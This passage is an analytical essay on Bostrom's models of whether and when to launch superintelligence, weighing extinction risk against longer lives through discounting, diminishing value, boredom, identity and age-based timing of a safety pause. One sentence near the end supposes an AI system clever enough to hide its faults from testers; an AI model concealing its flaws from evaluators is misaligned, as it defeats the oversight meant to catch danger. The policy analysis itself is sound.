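One participant in the discussion, who holds a suffering-focused view, said that the poor state of civilisation makes launching AI even less appealing to someone who gives priority to suffering. The likely reason is that the worst outcomes count for more than the best ones on this view, and a badly run civilisation is more likely to end up with the worst. The participant agrees with the pessimists that civilisation is unlikely to rescue itself by safer means, and can see why this might tempt others to gamble on AI. A gamble widens the range of outcomes in both directions, which can look attractive if you expect things to go badly anyway.

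The same reasoning applies to a selfish person with a large *b*. Feeling that you have little to lose is a reason to risk death, but not something worse than death, because however bad your prospects, you can still lose far more than the 40 years you have.

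## What a very long life is worth to the person living it

The break-even risk of 97 per cent assumes that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Few people live as though they believed this. In *How much should we value life?*, a programmer works out what would follow if they did. He puts the cost of the risk of dying in a car at about $250 a year for someone who expects to live another 50 years. If that person instead had a 10 per cent chance of living 100,000 years because superintelligence arrived in time, they would live 10,000 years on average. He puts their cost at about $25,000 a year and concludes that driving is probably not worth it.

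Someone who hopes to live for centuries but still drives to the cinema may not have thought about how many years they could lose in a crash. Or they may care less about the later centuries than about the next few decades, which can be reasonable.

### Caring less about later years

Pure time discounting means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. It is separate from the chance that you will die first, which the mortality hazard already covers. Bostrom uses 3 per cent a year as his medium rate. At that rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as this year, one 100 years from now counts for about 5 per cent as much, and one 500 years from now counts for about as much as ten seconds of this year.

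If *m* is a constant mortality hazard and *ρ* is the discount rate, a life is worth 1/(*m* + *ρ*) discounted years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ordinary 40 years are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2, and the 1,400 years are worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. The long life is worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, so the break-even risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 per cent. If life after AI is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to about 72 per cent.

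| Discount rate | Value of 40 years | Value of 1,400 years | Break-even risk | If later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32% | 66% |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, even living forever would be worth only 33.3 discounted years, so a cure that gives you a million years is worth hardly more than one that gives you a thousand. The 150-year lifespan that Amodei predicts would leave a 35-year-old with 115 more years, which gives a break-even risk of about 30 per cent. Longevity escape velocity would raise that risk by only another 14 percentage points.

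An impatient person should care much more about whether AI makes life better soon. With only a 10 per cent chance of getting the long life, a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the break-even risk from 77 per cent to 7 per cent. If AI also made life twice as good for everyone who survived it, cured or not, the break-even risk would rise to 54 per cent. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from the better life rather than the longer one.

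Discounting also makes driving sensible again. A person who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year and has the programmer's one-in-ten chance of living 100,000 years should raise the $250 to only about $267.

Discounting makes it easier for the chance of a long bad life to cancel the expected gain from a long good one. It shrinks the misery of the bad life, most of which is far away, but it shrinks the benefit of the good life just as much, while the 40 years you already have keep nearly half their value. Without discounting, given a 20 per cent risk of death and a 1 per cent chance of the long bad life, a bad year has to be 76 times as bad as a good year is good to cancel the gain. At a 3 per cent discount rate, it has to be only 23 times as bad.

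It is doubtful that anyone should discount their own life like this. At 3 per cent a year, you should prefer 19 days of agony a century from now to one day of the same agony tomorrow. When the 19 days came, you would probably think you had made a terrible choice. Many philosophers hold that the date of an experience is not in itself a reason to care less about it, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it is. He includes discounting because decision-makers are sometimes assumed to discount the future.

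You can also easily overestimate your own impatience. You may prefer money now to money later because you expect to be richer later, or because you doubt that you will ever get the money. Neither reason makes a happy year in the 23rd century worth less to you than a happy year now. The 44 per cent figure is therefore right for someone who really is that impatient, but others need not adopt it.

### When each extra year adds less

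You can value distant years fully and still think that the more years you have, the less another one adds. In Bostrom's example, most people would value ten extra years more if they were otherwise going to die at 30 than at 1,390.

He models this with a power utility function, a formula that converts years into value:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*).

Here *x* is the number of years and *γ*, the curvature, sets how quickly extra years lose value. At *γ* = 0, every year counts the same. At Bostrom's medium curvature of 0.26, value grows with the 0.74th power of the number of years, so 1,400 years are worth 35^0.74, or about 13.9, times as much as 40 years. That is far less than the 35 times at *γ* = 0, but the break-even risk falls only to 1 − 1/13.9, or about 93 per cent.

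The 0.26 figure comes from health economists' studies of how people value different lengths of life, which typically imply a curvature between 0.15 and 0.35. Across that range, the break-even risk goes from 95 to 90 per cent. But the people surveyed have no experience of living for centuries, so extending the curve to 1,400 years is largely guesswork.

You can estimate your own curvature by asking what risk of immediate death you would accept to double your remaining years. Bostrom observes that few people would take this gamble on a coin flip. A curvature of 0.26 implies that you would refuse the coin flip but accept a risk of up to 40 per cent, which plenty of people would also refuse.

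Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes slightly more than five doublings. The power function assumes that you would accept the same risk for each one, which gives these results:

| Highest risk you would take to double your remaining years | Break-even risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% |

Someone who would take no more than a 5 per cent risk to double their remaining years should therefore refuse a 25 per cent risk from AI, even with a guaranteed cure. Such caution seems reasonable for medium-sized gambles with one's life, and it changes the conclusion far more than the curvature from the health studies does.

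The power function may also be the wrong shape, since someone might take a 10 per cent risk to go from 40 years to 80 but no risk to go from 700 to 1,400. As a check, Bostrom tries an exponential function in which the value of a life approaches a ceiling. With the setting he uses, that ceiling equals about 250 years at full value. Applied to undiscounted years, the function gives a break-even risk of about 85 per cent.

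Diminishing value has more effect when combined with discounting. At a 3 per cent discount rate and with life twice as good after AI, the two lives are worth 18.2 and 65.1 discounted years. The second is 3.58 times the first, and 3.58^0.74 is about 2.57, so the break-even risk is about 61 per cent.

Bostrom applies the function to the average number of years an outcome offers, rather than to each possible lifespan. Someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years might die next week or live to 5,000, and a person who gains less from later years should dislike that spread. The shortcut makes almost no difference in the go/no-go model, because both lives have a constant risk of death and so the same kind of spread. Using every possible lifespan changes the 61 per cent to about 62 and leaves the 93 per cent the same.

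Whether you apply the function to the average lifespan or to each possible lifespan matters much more if you doubt the cure. A 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years and a 90 per cent chance of 40 average out to 176 years. Without discounting, the break-even risk is 67 per cent if you apply the function to that average, and 56 per cent if you apply it to the two outcomes separately. The second figure is the right one to use because most people in this example get 40 years and a few get 1,400, but nobody gets about 176. At a 1 per cent chance of the cure, the break-even risk is only 11 per cent.

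### More money or more years

Economists usually assume that extra money loses value to a person much faster than Bostrom assumes extra years of life do. Jones (2023) shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much this matters for AI risk.

In Jones's simple model, a planner decides how long society should run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because another dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner should turn the AI off when the ratio reaches 10, which is the 10 per cent growth rate divided by the 1 per cent risk.

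How soon that happens depends on the curvature, which here describes how quickly extra consumption loses value:

| Curvature for consumption | Years the AI runs | How much richer people get | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as rich | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% richer | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% richer | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner should never start the AI at any of these curvatures, because starting it would require a ratio of 5 and the ratio is already 6. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model is similarly cautious at any curvature above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

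At a curvature of 2 or more, even infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. With Jones's numbers and a curvature of 2, a year of average American life is worth 6 and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. A person should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven risk of death (about 14 per cent) to become infinitely rich.

Longer life has no such limit. Jones finds that if AI also lowers mortality, the same cautious planner can accept large extinction risks. He explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". An AI catastrophe takes away years of life and a cure for ageing adds them, so a planner can compare them directly without first asking how much people enjoy extra money. If AI doubled a person's remaining years without changing consumption, and each year counted equally, the break-even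 risk would be 50 per cent, more than three times the risk worth taking for infinite wealth.

His curvature of 2 and Bostrom's 0.26 are compatible because his applies to money and Bostrom's to years of life. A person with all the money they could ever use can still badly want another decade.

Jones's model also casts doubt on the assumption that life after AI would be twice as good. In the model, infinite consumption would make the average American's life only a sixth better. Wealth alone could double the value of a year only for someone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year. For anyone richer, the improvement would have to come from something else, such as relief from pain, depression or loneliness. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, since higher consumption would do more for them.

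### Whether you would get bored

All these calculations assume that someone could go on enjoying life for centuries. The philosopher Bernard Williams denied this in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case", which takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos is 342 years old because her father gave her an elixir of life, which has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

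Williams's argument starts from what he called categorical desires, which give you a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires depend on your being alive anyway. You want your dinner hot if you are going to eat dinner, but that is no reason to go on living. Williams thought that categorical desires come from a person's character, and that a character can support only so many of them.

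Someone who lives long enough therefore faces a dilemma. If their character stays the same, they will eventually have done everything that could matter to a person like them. If it changes enough to give them new desires, it becomes unclear why the person they are now should look forward to that life. Williams concluded that endless life would be intolerable for anyone, and that it can be good to die before boredom sets in.

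Williams's argument still applies to a life that lasts 1,400 years rather than forever. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has pointed out that the reasoning applies just as much to a very long life. Elina is tired of her life after 342 years. If the risk of death stayed constant and people lived another 1,400 years on average, about four in five would live for at least another three hundred.

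Still, the argument is weak as a claim about everyone. Williams generalised from a fictional woman whose friends kept dying while she stayed the same, and loneliness could explain her state as well as boredom does. People also differ a lot in how easily they get bored. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures satisfy you once and for all, like climbing a mountain to prove that you can, while others can be enjoyed again and again, like good food, music, sex and conversation. A mix of these repeatable pleasures might stay enjoyable indefinitely, though it is less obvious that they would give you much reason to go on living if you had no projects left.

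Boredom also weakens the case for hoping only slightly if it takes three hundred years to set in. If every year after that is worth nothing, the long life contains an average of 270 worthwhile years, and the break-even risk is still 85 per cent. If boredom set in after only one century, the break-even risk would be 59 per cent. These figures assume that you could stop living when you had had enough, as Elina did.

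### Whether it would still be you

The other half of Williams's dilemma is more troubling for someone thinking only of themselves. If you become a very different person over a thousand years, you may have little selfish reason to care what happens to that person.

Derek Parfit developed this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He used the term "psychological connectedness" for the links between you and your future self, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over time, so you are linked far more closely to yourself next year than to yourself in forty years. Parfit thought that connectedness is a large part of what matters in survival, and that it can be rational to care less about your further future when you will be less connected to the person you are now.

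Giving less weight to future years as your connection to your future self weakens has much the same effect as time discounting, but it is better justified because the discount depends on the connection rather than the date. If the connection halves every 50 years, the effective discount rate is about 1.4 per cent and the break-even risk is about 62 per cent. If it halves every 25 years, the break-even risk is about 46 per cent, close to the result for 3 per cent discounting. Nobody has measured how fast the connection would weaken in a person who stayed young for centuries, and some traits might never fade.

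Jeff McMahan applied a similar idea to death in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He argued that how much you lose by dying depends on how good your future would have been and how closely your present mind is connected to the one that would have enjoyed it. In one of his examples, you are 20 and have a disease that will painlessly kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, most likely happy ones, but would erase all your memories and radically change your character and values. McMahan thought that most people would at least doubt that taking it was wise. If they are right, sixty good years after such a change may be worth less to you than five years without it.

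His patient changes overnight, though, and has no say in who they become. A person who lived for centuries would change gradually, and largely through their own choices and experiences. Most people want some change of this kind. A 10-year-old has little in common with the 70-year-old they will become, but we don't usually think this gives the child much less reason to want to grow old.

At every age, the long-lived person would also be closely connected to themselves a decade later, so at 700 they would have as much reason to go on as you have now. That doesn't refute Parfit, because the question is what the whole life is worth to you today. But a discount based on connectedness is better founded than one based on dates, and someone who thinks their selfish concern should depend on connectedness can reasonably set the highest risk they would accept well below 97 per cent. A hedonist who thinks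 that any pleasure in their future is equally theirs has no reason to apply the discount.

### Seventy years as a full life

A more traditional view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that about 70 years are enough. On this view, dying earlier is bad, but living much longer makes nobody significantly better off, just as you can't pour more into a full cup. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which is mainly about fairness between patients. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but on the full cup view about 70 would still be enough.

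In its strictest form, the view holds that no year after 70 counts, which removes most of the longevity argument for the young. Suppose a woman of 30 can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before she turns 70. AI could raise that only to about 39.4, so her break-even risk would be about 6 per cent. If AI also made those years twice as good, that risk would rise to about 53 per cent. For a man of 75, none of his remaining years would count, so he would have none to gain or lose.

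That last result is a good reason to reject the strict form, which implies that curing a cheerful 75-year-old of pneumonia does him no good. Hardly anybody believes that. A milder version, on which years after 70 are worth less but still worth having, is much more plausible. It is a case of diminishing value in which the value of each extra year drops sharply at 70.

Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with what usually comes with it: illness, loneliness, lost abilities and the feeling of being a burden. People may see little point in living to 120 because they picture forty more years of that. If medicine restored their health, and their friends and family lived on too, he sees no reason why extra years should stop being valuable at 70. This is a strong reply to anyone who holds the view because they fear decline. But someone might also hold it because they think a life needs a beginning,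 a middle and an end, and better health would not remove that objection.

He also cites a 1998 study in which Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

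If these patients had already had all the life they wanted, they could have given up months of their remaining life and lost nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that people don't stop valuing life at 70, even when they are ill. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would value centuries more, because someone who wants to keep most of next year might want only ten more years.

### How long people want to live

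In surveys, most people say they want to live far less than 1,400 years. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120; 38 per cent said yes and 56 per cent said no. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

How long people say they want to live depends heavily on how healthy they expect to be. In 2016, Donner and colleagues reported that a large majority of a thousand Americans wanted to live to 120 or beyond if they were guaranteed to stay physically and mentally healthy. This supports Bostrom's suspicion that many people who reject a very long life do so because they imagine spending the extra years in old age.

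People may also be bad at predicting what they will want. The decision-makers in the hospital study misjudged what the patients they spoke for wanted, and a healthy 35-year-old may be no better at guessing their own wishes at 90. Someone who now thinks 90 years would be plenty might feel differently at 90 if they had a young body and things they still wanted to do.

But suppose you really do want to stop at 90. If you are 35 and would otherwise die at 75, a cure for ageing is worth at most 15 extra years to you. Even if the cure were certain and every year counted equally, your break-even risk would be about 27 per cent.

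## Sooner or later: how the answer changes with age

If you hope for transformative AI in your lifetime, whether you should want it next year or in 2045 depends mainly on how much safer AI would become during the wait and how likely you are to die during it. The safety gain is the same for everyone, but an 80-year-old is more than fifty times as likely as a 30-year-old to die during the wait.

### Who will live to see it

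Current forecasts put AGI between six years and about a quarter of a century away. In July 2026, the combined forecast of some 1,900 people on Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely.

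Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. The institute's question sets a high bar, requiring AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The table below shows how likely people of three ages are to be alive on these dates. It extends the earlier life table for an 80-year-old to younger ages at the same rate, and adds a 0.05 per cent yearly risk of death at every age from accidents and other causes unrelated to ageing. The real figures differ by country and sex.

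| Age now | Chance of dying this year | Alive in October 2032 | Alive in 2042 | Alive in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 55 | 0.5% | 96% | 84% | 65% |
| 80 | 5% | 67% | 14% | under 1% |

A 30-year-old will very probably live to see AGI if any of these forecasts is right, and a 55-year-old has about a two-in-three chance even if the latest one is right.

The bottom row makes the 80-year-old's prospects look worse than they are, because AGI could arrive well before the median date. If it had a 3 per cent chance of arriving each year, the median date would be 2049, and she would have about a one in four chance of living to see AGI.

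### A model with a launch date

Bostrom's timing model keeps the two mortality hazards of his go/no-go model, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, but adds a choice of launch date. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls by a constant fraction each year, called the safety progress rate. At a rate of 10 per cent, an initial risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two.

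If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect to live

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years. The first part is the time they live while waiting. The second is their chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The letter *r* is the safety progress rate in continuous form, −ln(1 − *g*), where *g* is the yearly fraction. For 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105.

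The best date is the one that makes *E*(*t*) as large as possible:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. With 10 per cent progress a year, launching at once is then best at any risk below about 19 per cent. Above that, the best wait depends on the starting risk and on how people value their years:

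| What people value | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, life after AI twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each extra year adding less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that people stand to gain, while the next few years, which the launch puts at risk, keep nearly all their value. The prospect of a better life after AI favors a shorter wait, because impatient people want that life to begin sooner.

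Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best wait. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, if the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, it is best not to wait, because the deaths during the delay would outweigh the small gain in safety. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but 3.9 years if it falls by 50 per cent, because the risk becomes low enough sooner.

The exact dates deserve little trust, partly because a large change in the date can make a small difference to the outcome. A commenter on the forum copy of Bostrom's paper rebuilt the model and found that at 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, launching after 11 years instead of 8 months would lower life expectancy by only a tenth, from 1,120 years to 1,008. (The same commenter found an error in the published table. At 95 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress, the best wait is about 31 years,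 not 14.)

### When another year of waiting pays

A simple rule that you can apply to yourself follows from the formula. Suppose AI is ready today and has a probability *p* of killing you. Delaying the launch by a year changes three things.

The launch becomes safer, by about *r* × *p*. You might die during the year, with probability *m*₀, though this costs you the long life only if the launch would have gone well, so the loss is *m*₀ × (1 − *p*). And you get a year of ordinary life before you face the danger. That year is worth 1/1,400 of what you hope to gain, which is the same number as *m*₁. Waiting therefore pays as long as

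*r* × *p* + *m*₁ > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*).

If the risk is 20 per cent and safety progress cuts it by a tenth each year, the left side comes to about 2.2 percentage points, nearly all of it from the safer launch. The right side is less than 0.1 points for a 30-year-old, 0.4 for a 55-year-old and 4 for an 80-year-old. A year's delay is therefore very good for the 30-year-old, good for the 55-year-old and bad for the 80-year-old.

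The crossover comes at a hazard of about 2.7 per cent a year, which people reach at about 73. If safety work reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the left side shrinks to less than 0.3 points and the crossover falls to about 50. Anyone older than the ages in this table should want the launch now, for their own sake, and anyone younger should want to wait:

| Present risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
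|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 57 | 77 |
| 20% | 50 | 73 | 92 |
| 50% | 64 | 87 | over 100 |

These ages come from applying the rule to the life table above. Bostrom says the old and the sick should generally prefer earlier dates, but he doesn't calculate a cutoff age. Using another country's death rates would move the cutoff by a few years, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about safety progress. Nobody has measured how fast AI is becoming safer, and if a year of delay made it no safer, everyone over about 29 would be better off with an immediate launch at 20 per cent risk.

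The rule also shows how long each person should want to wait. As time passes, the remaining risk shrinks, so there is less left to remove, and the person gets older, so each further year is more dangerous. At some point the two sides are equal:

| Present risk and yearly progress | Age 30 | Age 55 | Age 80 | Bostrom's average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling 10% a year | 13 years | 1 year | no wait | no wait |
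| 20%, falling 10% a year | 20 years | 8 years | no wait | 8 months |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 24 years | 13 years | nearly 3 years | 9.4 years |
| 20%, falling 1% a year | 18 years | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | 29 years | 8 years | no wait | no wait |

In the second row, the 30-year-old would have an 80 per cent chance of the long life if the launch were today and a 94 per cent chance if it came in 20 years. The 55-year-old's chance would rise from 80 to 86 per cent with an 8-year wait. In the fourth row, the 30-year-old's best wait is nearly as long as in the second, but it raises the chance of the long life by only about one percentage point. The main benefit of that wait is 18 more years of ordinary life before the launch.

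Even an 80-year-old should want to wait if the risk from AI is 50 per cent and falling reasonably fast. Old age is a reason to hurry only when waiting adds more danger than it removes, and waiting can remove a lot when the risk starts at 50 per cent.

If the best wait is three years today, the best remaining wait a year from now will be two years, because the risk falls in the meantime. A world that reran the model every year would therefore still launch eventually. One commenter objected that it never would, because the best wait would be three years again each time. That would be true if the risk stayed the same.

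In a footnote, Bostrom raises a more serious version. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of them may have its own reasons to delay. Under the rule, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, a particular 30-year-old would want to wait 20 years. But if the decision always suited whoever was 30 at the time, the wait would be about 44 years, until the risk had fallen to 0.2 per cent.

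### Everyone at the hazard of a 72-year-old

The last column of that table is odd. At 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, the average person should wait 8 months, yet a 55-year-old should wait 8 years and a 30-year-old should wait 20 years. Since most people alive are younger than 55, the average person's wait should surely be much longer.

This is because Bostrom gets his 40 remaining years by giving everyone a constant 2.5 per cent risk of dying each year. In the life table above, people reach that risk at about age 72. A real person with 40 years left is about 40 years old, has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of dying this year, and faces most of their risk decades from now.

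This hardly matters for the choice between AI now and no AI ever, because only the total number of years counts. But it matters a great deal for a choice between AI this year and AI next year, which depends on how many people will die in the meantime.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day shows how large the difference is. It amounts to about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If *m*₀ is 0.76 per cent instead of 2.5, the risk below which it is best to launch at once falls from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent, again with 10 per cent progress. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. This calculation is not in his paper, but it uses his numbers and suggests that his undiscounted model makes hurrying look much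 better for existing people than it is.

DaystarEld, a critic in the forum discussion, complained that the paper took the standpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family", because Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to get much longer lives without superintelligence. The description is fairly accurate for a different reason. Because the model assumes a constant hazard, it treats a 10-year-old like a 72-year-old for the purpose of timing.

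The model is less misleading for young people when the risk is high. If the risk is 50 per cent and falling by 10 per cent a year, even the high hazard gives a wait of more than nine years. So the error matters most to people who think the danger is moderate, between about 5 and 30 per cent, where many researchers' estimates lie.

### Illness, misery and impatience

Age is only a stand-in for the chance of dying soon. A 30-year-old with a disease that gives them a 5 per cent chance of dying each year is in the same position as a healthy 80-year-old. The risk of death doubles about every seven years of age, so an illness that doubles your risk adds about seven years to your age for this purpose. A 66-year-old with such an illness is therefore at the crossover that a healthy person reaches at 73.

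A delay between AI and the cure gives older people even more reason to want AI soon. If the treatment comes ten years after the launch, each year of postponing the launch adds a year you must survive before treatment, when you are ten years older. The crossover age therefore also falls by ten years, from 73 to 63.

Doubt about the cure has the opposite effect on older people. An 80-year-old who gives herself no more than a 1 per cent chance of being cured does slightly better by waiting a year at 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, because the launch puts her remaining nine or so years at risk for little expected gain.

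Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable should prefer earlier dates, because they have less to lose and more to gain. This depends on how patient they are. Suppose life after AI would be ten times as good as someone's present life. If they value distant years fully, they lose only about 1/1,400 of the good life to come by waiting a year, and the crossover age stays at about 73. So a miserable 30-year-old should put up with another 20 years of misery to raise their chance of 14 wonderful centuries from 80 to 94 per cent.

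Few people could look at it that way. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, all 14 centuries are worth only about 33 years, and each year of delay reduces their value by about 3 per cent. The miserable person should then want the launch at once, even at 20 and in perfect health. For someone whose life is already as good as it would be after AI, the same discounting is a reason to wait slightly longer, and it raises the crossover age to about 76.

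### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom splits the wait into two phases because nobody can launch a superintelligence today and safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before AGI is fully released.

He expects the pause to be the more productive of the two. During phase 1, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work later. Once AGI exists, they can examine the real thing, run it under restrictions, look for the ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. The easiest problems go first, so progress slows down again. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is already available, the stages look like this:

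| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | A 20% risk ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Fourth | no limit | 2% | slowly falls further |

The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months, and by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five years. Bostrom finds that the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, whether the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent. Here he assumes a 3 per cent discount rate, that life is twice as good after AI, and that extra years gradually lose value.

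People of all ages can agree on the start of such a pause. At 70 per cent progress a year, waiting benefits even an 80-year-old whenever the risk is above about 4 per cent. People of different ages disagree about when the pause should end. For people who count every year equally and start from a 20 per cent risk, the rule gives a pause of 3.6 months for an 80-year-old, about two and a half years for a 55-year-old and nearly 15 years for a 30-year-old.

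The advice to reach AGI quickly is more divisive. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, Bostrom calculates that at a 20 per cent starting risk it would be best to skip phase 1 altogether, if that were possible, and launch 1.3 years from now. When time is scarce, it is better spent on the fast safety progress early in the pause than on the slow progress before it. The 80-year-old has every reason to agree. The 55-year-old would keep about one of the five years before AGI. The 30-year-old has no selfish reason to hurry, because they have time for both kinds of progress.

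The case for hurrying also depends on the assumption that haste sacrifices only the safety work people would have done in the skipped years. If companies cut corners to go faster, AGI could be more dangerous when it arrives. The burst of progress at the start of the pause is also a guess, though a reasonable one, since people usually learn more from the real object than from a model of it. But a system clever enough to hide its faults might be harder to study than earlier systems.

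Somebody also has to be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome way is for the leading company to use up its lead over its rivals, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. That might be long enough for the first stage in the table, which is all the 80-year-old wants, but hardly for the second. A longer pause would need a government or an international agreement, and he lists many ways this could go wrong. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, or computers might keep improving during the pause so that AI advances explosively when it ends. In those cases *r* could be close to zero, or even negative, and the young would lose their reason to wait too.

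Testing could make the pause more useful. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows at first how dangerous the finished system is. Developers test it each time their safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. They can launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. The second result would suit the old, who lose most from a delay if the system was safe all along.

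### If death rates change

If better medicine halved the death rate at every age, every crossover age would rise by about seven years. An 80-year-old would then be roughly at the crossover for a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, and the 55-year-old's best wait would lengthen from 8 years to 12.

Bostrom tries a much larger change, in which the mortality hazard drops to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI exists, before anyone releases it. In the scenario from the table of stages, the best pause at 50 per cent risk rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 with a discount rate of 3 per cent, and to 14.9 with a rate of 1.5 per cent. At 20 per cent risk and the 3 per cent rate, it stays at 1.3 years. Few people would then die while waiting, but people would still be impatient and further safety progress would be slow.

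DaystarEld's main objection concerns this part of the paper. Bostrom concedes that a breakthrough against ageing could make the best launch date considerably later. He models safety progress in great detail but gives no probability for such a breakthrough. DaystarEld argues that Bostrom therefore treats the chance as close to zero in his main tables. Bostrom answered with general remarks about cryonics and longevity research but gave no figures.

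The objection is sound, and it matters most to people in middle age. A 30-year-old already faces little risk over the next two decades, so better medicine would hardly change their preference over that period. An 80-year-old can't count on a medical breakthrough arriving in time. But a 55-year-old who expects one within 15 years has much less reason to accept a risky launch now.

Death rates could also go up. Bostrom considers the possibility that they double once AGI exists, perhaps because weaker AI systems have spread dangerous weapons. The best pause at 20 per cent risk then shrinks from 1.3 years to about six and a half months. Unlike ageing, a war or an engineered pandemic would threaten the young as well, so a 30-year-old could want a pause nearly as short as their grandparents would.

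### The price of an extra year or two

In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Suppose this led to an extra year or two before transformative AI. Suppose also that AI would otherwise have arrived in October 2032 with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that each extra year reduces that risk by a tenth. These are the chances of living to see AI and surviving its arrival:

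| Age now | No delay | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| 55 | 77.0% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| 80 | 53.5% | 50.0% | 46.1% |

If surviving means another 1,400 years, each percentage point added to the chance of surviving adds 14 years of life expectancy. One extra year of delay then raises life expectancy by about 26 years for the 30-year-old and about 17 for the 55-year-old, but lowers it by about 50 for the 80-year-old. She loses more than she would at her current 5 per cent annual risk of death, because she will be 86 when the delay starts and will have a 9 per cent chance of dying during the extra year.

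The benefit to the others depends on what people do with the extra time. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, the 30-year-old would gain about 0.1 points from an extra year and the 55-year-old would lose about half a point. A slowdown that only postponed the same launch would therefore barely help the young and would harm everyone else.

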